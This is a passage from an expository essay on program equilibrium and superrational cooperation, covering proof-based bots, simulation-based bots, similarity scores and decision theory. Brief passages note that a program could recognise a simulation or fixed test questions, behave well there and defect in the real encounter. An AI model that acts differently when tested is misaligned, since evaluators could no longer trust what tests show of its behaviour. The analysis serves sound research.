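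### Programs with limited time

A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs. Critch therefore gave FairBot a budget k, the maximum number of characters in any proof it considers. If it finds no proof within the budget, it defects. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) call this version DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and Duclaux and colleagues call it DupocBot.

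Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, such as "two DupocBots with budget k cooperate". Suppose we can prove that, for every k, p(k) is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) characters. Then p(k) is provable for every k above some threshold, as long as f(k) grows fast enough. With an efficient proof system, f(k) only has to grow faster than the logarithm of k.

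DupocBot meets this condition easily because f(k) is k. A single proof covers every budget above the threshold. To apply it to a particular budget, the program only has to add a few lines that mention k, and writing k takes roughly as many characters as k has digits. A budget of a million has seven digits and a budget of a billion has ten, so as the budget grows, it soon leaves plenty of room for the proof. The theorem doesn't specify how high the threshold is.

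Critch extended the result to programs with quite different code. Two programs will cooperate if each is written to cooperate whenever it finds a proof that the other will, provided each program's budget is large enough and allows for the length of the other. Critch and colleagues also describe a program that acts at random, cooperating with probability q once it has proved that its partner cooperates with at least that probability. If q is at least one half, two copies of this program both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 90% when q is 0.95.

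The version of DupocBot that Critch and colleagues analyse searches for a proof by trying every possible string of characters in alphabetical order, which would take far too long. But the result doesn't depend on the order, and programs that tried the right proof first could finish in a fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two DupocBots with a better search method could cooperate on an ordinary computer, but they didn't build such a pair.

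### A friendlier rule that backfires

CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", cooperates unless it finds a proof within its budget that the other program will defect. It never exploits another program, because it defects only against programs that defect against it.

But two CupodBots with large budgets defect against each other. A proof that they defect would make them defect, so Löb's theorem shows that such a proof exists. The argument is the same as for two DupocBots, with cooperation and defection swapped. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty what two DupocBots would do, and about 95% expected the search for a proof to fail. Expecting the search to fail would also lead to the wrong prediction that two CupodBots cooperate.

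Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot would defect against CupodBot while CupodBot cooperated, but they couldn't prove it. The two programs look like mirror images, but that doesn't prove they take opposite actions, because the system in which they search for proofs might treat "cooperate" and "defect" differently.

Duclaux and colleagues solved this by specifying a proof system that treats the two actions alike. It represents them by 0 and 1 without saying which is which. Swapping the actions throughout a proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length. The outcome follows in three steps:

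1. DupocBot looks for a proof that CupodBot cooperates. CupodBot looks for a proof that DupocBot defects. If you swap the actions and the programs in one statement, you get the other, so either both searches succeed or both fail.
2. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate although CupodBot had proved that it would defect. A sound system can't prove something false, so this is impossible.
3. Both searches therefore fail. DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

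This holds for every budget, as long as both programs have the same one. The table shows the payoffs when the budget is large.

| | DupocBot | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|
| **DupocBot** | 3, 3 | 5, 0 |
| **CupodBot** | 0, 5 | 1, 1 |

DupocBot gets the full 5 here, though it wasn't designed to exploit anyone. CupodBot cooperates with it, but DupocBot can't prove this within its budget, so it defects.

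### Checking the proofs by computer

Arguments like these are easy to get wrong. Critch and colleagues describe another program, DIMCID, that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program will defect". They set its match with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, as an exercise marked "easy" and gave mutual cooperation as the answer. Duclaux and colleagues show that this answer is wrong. In formal logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so a proof that DIMCID defects also proves the statement DIMCID is trying to prove. By Löb's theorem, DIMCID finds such a proof when its budget is large, so it defects against CooperateBot.

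Duclaux and colleagues wrote their results in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code over about two months, but the check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof. Readers still have to trust the checker, an existing library of logic and ten new definitions. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from those definitions, but not that the definitions describe the situation readers care about.

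Some matches remain unsolved. Suppose a program searches for a proof that its partner is CupodBot, defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise. Against DupocBot, its search fails, so it cooperates. But DupocBot can prove that the program cooperates only by proving that the search fails, and that proof has to fit within the same budget as the search.

Such a proof doesn't always fit within the budget. Imagine a program that searches for a proof that it defects against a copy of itself, and cooperates if it finds one. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate, and the proved statement would be false. So it defects, and the statement is true but has no proof within the budget. PrudentBot got around a similar problem by using a stronger proof system, but a program with a limited budget would need a larger budget, and nobody knows how much larger. For DupocBot, the answer depends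 on how long it takes to prove that a system has no short contradictions, which is an open problem in logic.

### What the handshake depends on

The proof system has to be sound, and the software has to check proofs correctly. If Bill's program accepts a false proof that Rose's will cooperate, it may hand over his cap for nothing. Both programs also need to be able to search through long enough proofs. If DupocBot can only search proofs of up to ten characters, it can't prove anything useful and defects even against CooperateBot.

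The theorems assume that the code each program reads is the code the other one runs. If Rose could show Bill a copy of DupocBot and then run DefectBot, she would get 5 and he would get 0. Rosenschein and Genesereth's agents could cooperate because they had to carry out their deals. The handshake needs a similar guarantee, though Bill and Rose have to commit only to a program, not to an action.

"Cooperate" must also mean the same thing in both programs. DupocBot contains no payoffs and searches only for a proof that the other program will output C. If Rose's program used C for keeping her cap, Bill's program could correctly prove that hers would output C and still be exploited. Bill and Rose need to agree on what the actions mean before their programs interact.

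### Does this apply to people?

Suppose Ann has to choose between two partners for a Prisoner's Dilemma. One says, "I'll cooperate if I know you will. Otherwise I'll defect." The other says, "I'll defect if I know you will. Otherwise I'll cooperate." The results for DupocBot and CupodBot seem to imply that two people like the first would get along better than two people like the second. Most people would probably expect the opposite, and would choose the second partner.

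But people are rarely certain what someone else will do, so how they act when unsure matters most. When the programs' budgets are too small to prove anything, their default actions also decide the outcome, so two CupodBots cooperate and two DupocBots defect, as Ann would expect. The results reverse only when each program can prove what the other will do.

Critch and colleagues think this could matter for institutions. Two organisations may cooperate partly because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection. If they then open their records to each other, each may come to expect the other to defect, and defect as a result. Critch and colleagues therefore suggest that an institution should move to a policy like DupocBot's before it reveals its own workings.

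They also propose a "cooperative affidavit" for two institutions that already have such policies. Representatives inspect each other's rules, culture and staff, then sign a statement predicting that both institutions will cooperate. Members of each institution read it and conclude that the other will cooperate, and since their own policy is to cooperate in that case, the prediction comes true. Nothing enforces the affidavit, so it works only if the inspections were accurate and the policies are real.

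For people, though, Löb's theorem is at best an analogy. Suppose every customer of a bank would leave their money in it if they were sure that the others would. This resembles the theorem's assumption, since a shared belief in cooperation would lead to cooperation. But while a proof system that meets the theorem's conditions is certain to contain a proof of cooperation, the customers may never form that belief unless someone reassures them, and the bank may fail if they don't.

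In *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (2023), Payor suggests that members of real groups could appoint a leader whom they all trust to check that everyone is ready and then start the cooperation. This simplifies the reasoning, but a leader who checks carelessly leaves the group open to manipulation. He therefore also wants members to build trust in one another and to speak up if they can't verify something important. A group that can't establish that it is trustworthy may have to break up and reorganise.

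Another difficulty is that DupocBot defects against any program whose cooperation it can't prove within its budget, even one that would have cooperated. Critch and colleagues count this as a strength, because it gives authors a reason to write code that others can check. But some programs are hard to check even when their authors want to make it easy. For example, anyone with a copy of a neural network can read every number in it, but that doesn't give them a short proof of what it will do.

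## How much must agents know about each other?

A program that is hard to check may still be easy to run. Bill's program could therefore skip the proof and run Rose's program to see what it does. But if Rose's program also starts by running Bill's, neither will ever finish, as Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) note in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*.

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2019) found a simple solution. His program, εGroundedFairBot, cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs the other program against εGroundedFairBot and copies the other program's action.

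### Running the other program

Suppose Bill and Rose both submit this grounded FairBot with ε at 1%. Bill's program will probably run Rose's, which will probably run Bill's again, and so on. Each run has a 1% chance of cooperating outright, which ends the chain. Every earlier run then copies the move of the run it started, so Bill's program cooperates. Rose's program starts its own chain and cooperates too.

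If L is the average number of runs in a chain, then

L = 1 + (1 − ε) × L, so L = 1/ε

Every chain has at least one run, and with probability 1 − ε that run starts another chain of the same average length. So when ε is 1%, a chain takes 100 runs on average. An endless chain is possible in theory but has probability zero.

Oesterheld compares his program to tit-for-tat, where the last run in the chain corresponds to the first round. He shows that other strategies for repeated games can be turned into programs for a single encounter in the same way.

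Unlike FairBot, the grounded version can be exploited, though only with probability ε. Against DefectBot it averages 1 − ε instead of 1.

Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, asked whether programs that simulate can cooperate with programs that search for proofs. The grounded FairBot, which simulates, and DupocBot, which searches for proofs, cooperate with each other if DupocBot's budget is large enough. The grounded FairBot always cooperates if DupocBot does, because it either cooperates without simulating or copies DupocBot's action. A proof that DupocBot cooperates would therefore also show that the grounded FairBot cooperates, which is what DupocBot must prove before it cooperates. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists.

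### How small ε must be

A larger ε shortens the chain, but it also gives Rose's partner more cooperation for nothing. Suppose Bill switches to a program that cooperates with probability c. Rose's grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability

m = ε + (1 − ε) × c

Rose's program copies a separate run of Bill's program, not the one that decides his action, so the two final actions are independent. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Bill averages

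3cm + 5(1 − c)m + (1 − c)(1 − m) = 1 − c + 4m − cm

If his program always defects, c is 0 and he gets 1 + 4ε. This beats the 3 he would get from mutual cooperation only if ε is above one half.

Occasional defection sets a stricter limit. Substituting for m gives

1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)c − (1 − ε)c²

Bill's payoff equals 3 when c is 1, and its slope there is 1 − 3ε. If ε is more than 1/3, the slope is negative, so Bill gains by cooperating slightly less than always. If ε is 1/3 or less, his payoff rises all the way to c = 1, and no other program does better.

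For example, when ε is 0.4, a program that always defects gets only 2.6, but one that cooperates five times in six gets about 3.02. Rare defections are more tempting because if Bill rarely defects, Rose's program nearly always cooperates, and defecting then gains him 2 more than cooperating would. If he defects often, Rose's program often defects too, and defecting against that gains him only 1.

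At the limit of 1/3, a chain takes three runs on average, so simulation need not be slow. But the calculation assumes that Bill's program acts the same way in a simulation as in the real encounter. If it could recognise a simulation, it could cooperate there, defect in the real encounter and get 5.

### When one look is not enough

Sometimes only one side needs to simulate the other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives an example in which one player, say Ann, has 3 dollars and can keep them or send them to Ben. Sending doubles the money, and Ben can then keep all 6 dollars or return 4. If Ann sends the money and Ben returns 4, she ends up with 4 and he has 2, which they both prefer to her keeping the original 3.

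Ben could submit a program that always returns 4, and Ann could submit one that runs his before deciding. If her program runs his only once, Ben can profit by cheating occasionally. A program that keeps everything a quarter of the time passes Ann's check three times in four. When it passes, Ben averages 3 dollars, so his overall average is 2.25 dollars instead of 2.

Ann can prevent this by running Ben's program twice, with separate random choices, and sending the money only if it returns 4 both times. Ben's average then falls to about 1.69. If his program keeps everything with probability q, he gets

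(1 − q)² × (2 + 4q)

which is never more than 2. Ann never has to read Ben's code, and his program needs no information about hers.

### More than two players

Simulation becomes harder with a third player. If each grounded FairBot runs both of the others unless it cooperates outright, each run starts almost two more on average, so the runs tend to multiply. With ε at 1%, the process finishes only about 1% of the time.

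In some three-player games, a program can sustain cooperation by simulating one of the other players at random and copying its action. This works in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma because defecting punishes everyone else at once. But if a program has to punish one particular player, it needs to know who defected first, because the player it simulates might have defected only in response to someone else's defection.

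Cooper and colleagues solved this by giving each program a list of random numbers between 0 and 1. The program counts how many come before the first number below ε. If the count is 0, it acts immediately. If the count is 5, it runs all the programs, including itself, on shortened versions of the list, with counts from 0 to 4. Each simulation has a lower count than the run that started it, so the process ends.

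This also gives the program an imaginary history of several rounds, so it can check who defected first. Many of the simulations are duplicates, and storing their results keeps the average running time finite.

If all the programs have the same list, they can sustain almost any outcome that programs comparing each other's code could. The outcome only has to give each player more than the payoff the others could hold them down to, which is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

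Separate lists are enough in games where each player's action adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoff, whatever the others do. Suppose a player gains 5 by defecting, but each of the other two can respond by lowering her payoff by 3. If each notices with probability at least 1 − ε, she expects to lose at least 6 × (1 − ε), which is more than the 5 she gains when ε is below 1/6.

Other games need coordinated punishment. In Cooper and colleagues' example, three pirates have 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if they all cooperate. If the first pirate defects, he gets 14 unless the other two both hire lawyers, in which case everyone gets 9.

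With a shared list, the other two can notice his defection together. With separate lists, suppose he defects three quarters of the time and each of the others independently notices three quarters of the time. Both then hire a lawyer in only nine cases out of 16, and he averages 10.75 pieces. They could hurt him slightly more by defecting themselves, but he would still average 10.66. Cooper and colleagues proved that if programs relying on simulation can't punish a player by refusing to halt, they can't sustain full cooperation here without shared randomness.

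### What happened in real tournaments

Access to another program's code helps only a program that can analyse it, and programmers have found such programs difficult to write. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) reports that the top three entries in a 2013 tournament ignored their opponents' code and played at random. The tournament allowed any kind of program, and attempts to analyse such varied code had largely failed. A follow-up in 2014 gave entrants a built-in way to simulate their opponents safely.

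Simple text searches were another substitute for analysis. Filan, in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, describes a contest run on Manifold, a prediction-market site, for short programs with a time limit. Many entries cooperated if they found a string of characters supposed to mean "I will cooperate with you". But anyone can paste such a string into a program that defects. In the same interview, Oesterheld recalls an earlier tournament in which he thinks the winner did this.

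The Manifold contest also let people submit three programs and bet on which would win. Filan realised afterwards that the best plan would have been to bet on one program and enter others that cooperated only with it.

Glass ran a tournament in which each strategy was a short text instead of a program. One player could split a sum of money with another or keep it all. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' texts and applied the first player's strategy to the second. Nine strategies played each other and themselves.

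| Strategy | Final place | Strategies that shared with it |
|---|---|---|
| Share with those who would share with me | 1st | 8 of 9 |
| Always share | 8th | 5 of 9 |
| Never share | 9th | 1 of 9 |

Like FairBot's rule, the winning strategy's rule is circular when the strategy meets itself, and the language model resolved this by choosing to share. Conditional cooperation was easier here than it is for programs because the model could recognise two differently worded texts as similar strategies. It also applied each text as written, so nobody could describe one strategy and play another. The payoffs helped too, because with a sum of 60, players gained about five times as much from receiving a share as they lost by giving one.

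### One number for how alike two programs are

An agent might learn much less than this about its partner. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) let each program see only one number, which is lower when the two programs are more alike. A trusted third party could supply this number, or agents might see that they came from the same code base.

The simplest way to use the score is a threshold policy, which cooperates if the score is at most θ and defects otherwise. If Bill and Rose choose thresholds θ₁ and θ₂, each of their programs sees

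score = |θ₁ − θ₂| + noise

Each program gets its own noise, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If both choose a threshold of 1, the score never exceeds it and both always cooperate.

Suppose Bill lowers his threshold by a small amount d so that his program defects more. This also raises the score by d, so his chance of cooperating falls by 2d. Rose's threshold hasn't changed, so her chance of cooperating falls by only d. In the paper's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5. Bill gains 1 whenever he defects instead of cooperating, and loses 3 whenever Rose defects instead of cooperating. By lowering his threshold he would gain 2d and lose 3d, so he doesn't lower it.

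If a lone defector gets 5, full cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. Bill now gains about 4d, because each extra defection earns him 2 more, and still loses about 3d. The highest threshold they can share in equilibrium is 2/3, at which each cooperates two thirds of the time and averages about 2.56.

A more sensitive score would solve this. If it counted the gap between their thresholds twice, lowering Bill's threshold by d would reduce his cooperation by 3d and Rose's by 2d. He would gain about 6d from cooperating less and lose about 6d from Rose cooperating less, which is just enough to sustain full cooperation. The score can therefore be noisy, but it has to respond strongly enough when one program becomes slightly less cooperative.

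The threshold must also suit the noise. Oesterheld and colleagues analysed a game with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and noise that clusters around a single most likely value, as in a bell curve. The two thresholds had to be equal and no higher than that value. With higher thresholds, Bill could reduce his own cooperation by more than twice as much as he reduced Rose's.

In principle, even a score with only two values can support the same cooperative outcomes as full access to code. The score could be 0 if both programs are exactly the ones intended for an agreement and 1 otherwise. But someone would have to design it for that particular agreement, which would be most of the work.

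More natural scores are lowest when the players are copies of each other, and they treat both players alike. Oesterheld and colleagues studied scores that meet these conditions and one other, in symmetric games where each action adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff. They proved that if no other outcome is better for both players than a given equilibrium, that equilibrium gives them equal payoffs. This removes some of the disagreement about which equilibrium to choose.

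They also tested whether neural networks could learn this kind of cooperation. In their game, cooperating and defecting were both complicated functions that a network had to learn. Each network received a payoff of −1 if both cooperated and −5 if both defected. The two networks took turns learning to respond better to each other.

Networks that started from scratch generally learned to defect, averaging −5.26 over 26 runs. Cooperating with similar partners benefits a network only if its partner has the same policy, so neither network gained by adopting that policy first. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore first trained each network to do well against both copies of itself and random networks. After this preparation, 26 of 28 pairs learned partly cooperative policies, and all 28 pairs averaged −2.77. The preparation alone had produced nearly full cooperation, but the networks quickly lost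 some of it when they trained against each other.

### A belief about the other program

An agent may know something about its partner other than how similar they are, such as which company made the partner or how it answered some test questions. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a belief about its opponent, which assigns a probability to each program the opponent might be. The belief depends on which program the opponent really is, but two different opponents may produce the same belief.

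At one extreme, Rose's program always receives a belief that assigns 100% probability to Bill's actual program, which is the same as reading his code. At the other extreme, it receives the same belief whatever program Bill submits. His choice of program then can't affect what Rose's program does, so he might as well choose an action directly, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome.

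Even a detailed belief about another agent may not make cooperation possible. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if players can always change their program's action without changing what the other player sees, programs that don't randomise can sustain only the equilibria of the original game, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma they defect. Suppose Rose can test Bill's program on a fixed set of questions. Bill can submit a program that behaves well on those questions and defects everywhere else. The tests can deter this only if his program can't tell them apart from the real encounter.

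To study cases between the extremes, Duclaux and colleagues adapted eight programs, including CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot and CupodBot. Each adapted program adds up the probabilities of the opponents it would cooperate with if it knew who they were, and cooperates if the total is at least α, its level of caution. With α at 0.8, for instance, DupocBot cooperates only if it is at least 80% sure that it faces a program it would cooperate with. Unlike the original DupocBot, it can lose to a defector, because it may cooperate when its actual opponent is a program it would have defected against if it had known.

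They began with full transparency and payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. There were 21 extreme equilibria, which are the corner points of the full set. These fell into three groups:

| Group | Chance that both cooperate | Payoff for each player |
|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 100% | 2 |
| One equilibrium with a mix of programs | 61% | 1.5 |
| Mutual defection | 0% | 0 |

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players chose DupocBot with a probability of at least 1/9. No other program appeared in all of them.

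Duclaux and colleagues then used replicator dynamics to see which equilibria a population would reach. In this model, programs meet at random, and those that earn more than average become more common. Every simulated population ended in full cooperation. Only DupocBot survived in some populations, but in most it coexisted with CooperateBot and TitForTatBot, which cooperated with both. Defectors would have done better than cooperators in a population made up only of CooperateBot, but no program in the set could do better than DupocBot in a population of DupocBots.

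The result depended little on the choice of programs. In three of the four sets tested, every population reached full cooperation, and in the fourth, a set of ten programs, 97.5% did.

Duclaux and colleagues measured partial transparency from 0 to 1, as the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a belief removed. They tested 101 levels of transparency and nine levels of caution. In one version, programs were harder to tell apart if they behaved alike, and in the other, if their code was similar.

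Cooperation appeared suddenly in both versions. With caution at 0.8 and signals based on behaviour, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. More cautious programs needed more transparency:

| Caution (α) | Transparency needed, signals based on behaviour | Transparency needed, signals based on code |
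|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Below the required level, populations ended in mutual defection, apart from a few narrow ranges of low transparency where they kept cycling.

These thresholds don't carry over directly to other agents. The programs had only eight possible opponents to distinguish, while a real agent may face many more. All eight also had the same level of caution. Some outcomes involving DupocBot depend on the open question about proof lengths, so Duclaux and colleagues had to assume an answer. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold.

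## Can agents cooperate when neither can observe the other?

In Duclaux and colleagues' model, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome when programs learned nothing about each other. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that two players in this position should cooperate anyway if they know that they reason alike, and he called this way of choosing superrationality. He first made the argument in a 1983 magazine column and made it again in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985).

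### Hofstadter's argument

Suppose Bill and Rose must each decide whether to hand over their cap, without seeing each other or exchanging a word. The argument has five steps:

1. They face the same payoffs and have the same information.
2. Each decides by reasoning alone, and this is common knowledge between them.
3. A valid argument convinces everyone who follows it, so reasoning will lead them both to the same answer.
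4. They will therefore both cooperate or both defect. Neither can exploit the other.
5. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so each should cooperate.

Hofstadter compares the third step to arithmetic. Two schoolchildren in different parts of the country who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, though neither affects the other. If one of them first writes 49 and then corrects it, she changes her belief about the other child's answer but not the answer itself.

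The players could also choose at random. If both cooperate with the same probability p, each averages 1 + 3p − p², which is highest when p is 1, so they should always cooperate. But in some games, identical reasoners can succeed only by randomising. If the two robots that share a charging point each plug in with probability one half, then half the time exactly one of them charges.

The second step matters because a small doubt can grow. Hofstadter describes a game that a friend invented, in which 20 people each sit alone with a button. Anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. If the others decide independently, a player can expect to win more by holding back only if each of them is at least 89% likely to hold back too. A player who suspects that one person might waver realises that the others suspect this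 too, which gives everyone more reason to push.

### What twenty friends did

Hofstadter sent 20 friends a letter asking each to make a single choice, to cooperate or defect, which would count against all 19 others. In each pairing, two cooperators would get 3 dollars each and two defectors 1 dollar each, while a defector facing a cooperator would get 5 dollars and the cooperator nothing. Each person would get 57 dollars in total if everyone cooperated and 19 if everyone defected. Fourteen defected and got 43 dollars each, while the six who cooperated got 15 each.

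Some of the cooperators had reasons other than Hofstadter's. One flipped a coin, and another didn't want to be recorded as a defector in an international journal. One of the defectors, Scott Buresh, came close to Hofstadter's argument. He assumed that the others thought as he did, noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, and predicted that a third of them would cooperate. He then defected because that paid more against such a group, without treating his final decision as evidence about theirs.

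### Causes and evidence

Another friend, Sidney Nagel, wanted to cooperate and lost sleep over it, but he defected because his choice wouldn't affect anyone else's. Causal decision theorists reason this way, judging an action by what it would cause. By that standard Bill should defect, since defecting earns him more whatever Rose does.

Evidential decision theorists judge an action by the results they would expect if they learned they had taken it. If Bill and Rose think alike, his cooperation is evidence that she will cooperate too. Functional decision theorists treat a decision as the output of a procedure that may run in more than one place, and they ask which output would give the best results overall. If Rose's mind follows the same procedure as Bill's, they must make the same choice.

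*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) gives the example of 20 exact copies of one person deciding in identical circumstances. If nothing in their minds is random, one cannot defect while the rest cooperate. A causal decision theorist among them would still defect. But if she had learned the day before that someone was going to copy her, she would have committed herself to cooperating, since that would have caused her copies to cooperate too.

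A summary of this paper from the Foundational Research Institute (FRI) answers the objection that Bill's choice changes only what he expects Rose to do. In a universe governed by laws, it argues, flipping a light switch doesn't change what was going to happen either. A causal decision theorist could reply that the light would have stayed off if nobody had flipped the switch, while Rose would have done the same thing whatever Bill did. Functional decision theorists disagree about what Rose would have done. They think that if she and Bill run the same procedure, she would have chosen differently if he had.

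Treating an action as evidence about its outcome can also lead to a bad choice. In an example that Oesterheld takes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a gene makes people chew gum and also gives them throat abscesses. Chewing protects against the abscesses, both for people with the gene (89% of chewers die, against 99% of others) and for people without it (8% against 11%). But most chewers have the gene, so chewers die more often overall. Someone who gave up gum for that reason would raise their own risk of dying.

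Oesterheld replies that the gene causes the chewing, whereas two similar reasoners are connected by logic. Several decision theories take this difference into account, and their supporters would chew the gum and cooperate with a copy of themselves. He adds that even an evidential decision theorist may chew. The gene presumably works by making people crave gum, so a person who chews because she has read the study learns little about her genes by chewing.

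### How alike they must be

Bill and Rose don't have to be copies. Suppose she makes the same choice as he does with probability p, whichever he makes. His expected payoffs are

cooperating: 3 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 3p

defecting: 1 × p + 5 × (1 − p) = 5 − 4p

Cooperating is better when 3p is more than 5 − 4p, which means that p must exceed 5/7, or about 71%.

| Chance of the same choice (p) | Cooperating | Defecting |
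|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 70% | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 80% | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 100% | 3.0 | 1.0 |

Causal decision theorists accept the arithmetic but object to the probabilities it uses. When p is 80%, the calculation uses an 80% chance that Rose cooperates if Bill cooperates and a 20% chance if he defects. They argue that Bill's choice can't affect Rose's, so he should use the same probability in both cases. Defecting then has the higher expected payoff, whatever that probability is.

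Cooperating earns more than defecting only if the probability p that another player makes the same choice as you is high enough, and the threshold depends on the game. In Oesterheld's version of Hofstadter's letter, a cooperator gives 2 dollars to each of 19 others, and a defector takes 5 dollars for herself. Cooperating earns more if it makes each of the others more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points, more likely to cooperate, which corresponds to a p of only 57%. In Hofstadter's own version, the threshold stays at 5/7, or about 71%, however many people play, because the gain from defecting grows with the number of players.

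### Why it can help not to know

Bill can infer something about Rose's choice from his own only as long as he has no better evidence. Once he knows what she has done, he does better by defecting.

Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who can predict the players' answers almost perfectly. She tells a player who is about to post a "C" that 18 of the 19 others will defect. The player's own answer now gives him almost no further evidence about theirs, so he changes it to "D". But she has told all the players what to expect, and most of them defect for the same reason. They would defect even if she had told them everyone else was cooperating.

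The players could have avoided this by committing to cooperate before they heard the prediction. Oesterheld therefore favours "updateless" decision theories, in which an agent follows the plan it would have committed to before learning what it now knows, even if it never made the commitment.

### Agents with different goals

Bill and Rose want different caps, but their situations mirror each other. Oesterheld extends the argument to agents whose goals and circumstances have less in common. He assumes that how an agent makes decisions is largely separate from what it wants, so two agents can reason alike while pursuing different goals.

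In one thought experiment, agents live too far apart for any signal to pass between them, in a universe large enough to contain many reasoners. One agent wants only to reduce suffering, and there is little left that she can reach. She can reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 to her, or build a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 to agents who value those things. Elsewhere, an agent who wants the world to be interesting has nearly run out of ways to make it more so, but could relieve a great deal of suffering with little effort. Both do better if each serves the other's goal.

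Oesterheld argues that such agents should all pursue the same compromise, a weighted sum of their goals:

λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ

Here uᵢ measures how well an outcome serves agent i, and λᵢ is the weight given to that agent. If an agent gives its own goal extra weight, the others will probably do the same, and each will pass up chances to give another agent slightly more than it could get for itself. Oesterheld suspects that biased weights always waste some possible gains, though he has no formal proof. He suggests choosing weights that let all agents expect to gain equally.

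Once the agents share a compromise, each works where it has a comparative advantage, which means doing what it can do most cheaply relative to the others. One of Oesterheld's examples has two agents who will each control a share of a cake machine. Either can take one unit of cake or send the other 1.2 units. The first likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the second likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. They don't yet know which flavour the machine makes. If the flavours are equally likely, and a unit of cake is worth 2 in the preferred flavour and 1 in the other, their average payoffs are:

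| What both agents do | Average for each |
|---|---|
| Keep their own cake | 1.5 |
| Send it to the other | 1.8 |
| Give it all to whoever prefers the flavour | 2.2 |

If the machine turns out to make vanilla, the first agent gets nothing under the best plan and would now rather keep its cake. The plan works only if both agents are updateless or have committed to it in advance.

An agent that gives help doesn't need repayment from the agent it helps. Oesterheld describes six people in a ring who can each give 5 dollars to the next person or take 2 dollars for themselves. If everyone gives, each person gets 5 dollars, and if no one does, each gets 2. The argument for giving requires only a greater than 70% chance that the previous person in the ring chooses as you do.

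### Guessing what the others value

An agent has to guess what other agents' goals are if it wants to serve them without observing them. FRI suggests starting with the values people hold on Earth, on the assumption that other places are at least somewhat similar. The agent must also estimate how common each goal is among agents who reason as it does, and how easily it can serve that goal. It can't serve some goals at all, such as those of a distant agent that cares only about its own surroundings.

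These guesses may favour some agents over others. *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a follow-up to Oesterheld's paper from the Center on Long-Term Risk, points out that simple goals are easier to guess than local or unusual ones. It recommends rules of thumb instead of detailed calculations, such as helping others a great deal when this requires little sacrifice and not harming them for a small gain.

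Even a rule of thumb can be biased toward an agent's own goal. Suppose an agent with a popular goal decides, without looking much further, to do whatever benefits the most goals. It may believe the rule is impartial when it actually chose it because its own goal is popular. An agent with an unusual goal doesn't have that reason, so it may follow a different rule, in which case the first agent won't get the cooperation it expected. CLR calls this mistake "superrationalizing".

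### Whose estimate counts?

As Oesterheld notes, the correlation between Bill's and Rose's choices exists only in someone's beliefs. It is what Bill would conclude about Rose from learning his own choice, and it may depend on his prior beliefs. Nobody can measure p by watching Bill and Rose. If two agents always cooperated, a record of their choices would show no correlation, because neither choice ever varied.

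This matters if their estimates of p differ. Suppose Bill's is 80% and Rose's is 60%. Both compare expected payoffs the same way, but he cooperates and she defects, so he gets 0 and she gets 5. FRI claims that superrational cooperation makes such lopsided outcomes impossible. That is true of agents who decide alike, but Bill can be wrong about whether he and Rose do.

Oesterheld thinks some estimates can still be called correct, although there is no complete theory of how to find them. One guide he offers is that an action is evidence only about agents who share the reasons for it. If Bill cooperates because he accepts superrationality, his cooperation is no evidence about people who reject it. He also cannot settle on "everyone cooperates except Bill", because the same reasoning would lead Rose to "everyone cooperates except Rose".

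### Most agents are not alike

Hofstadter told his friends that they were all about equally bright, yet two picked at random would have made the same choice only 56% of the time. FRI accepts that it may be extremely rare for two people to reason similarly enough to cooperate on these grounds. Even two people who find superrationality convincing may differ in many other ways that affect their decisions.

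Oesterheld agrees that the conditions seldom hold on Earth, where people usually have better evidence about each other than their own choices provide. His argument relies instead on there being many distant agents. If one agent's cooperation makes each of a billion others one percentage point more likely to cooperate, that agent can expect 10 million more cooperators. But nobody can check whether those distant agents exist, what they want or how they reason. Copies of a single program are a more practical case, because they are alike by construction.

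Agents that are less alike might try to predict each other. In many stories about distant civilisations, they do this through nested simulations of each other. Writing an argument about the other agent, like the proof that two FairBots cooperate, would take much less computation. But such an argument needs a premise about how the other agent reasons, which is hard to establish for an agent that no one has observed.

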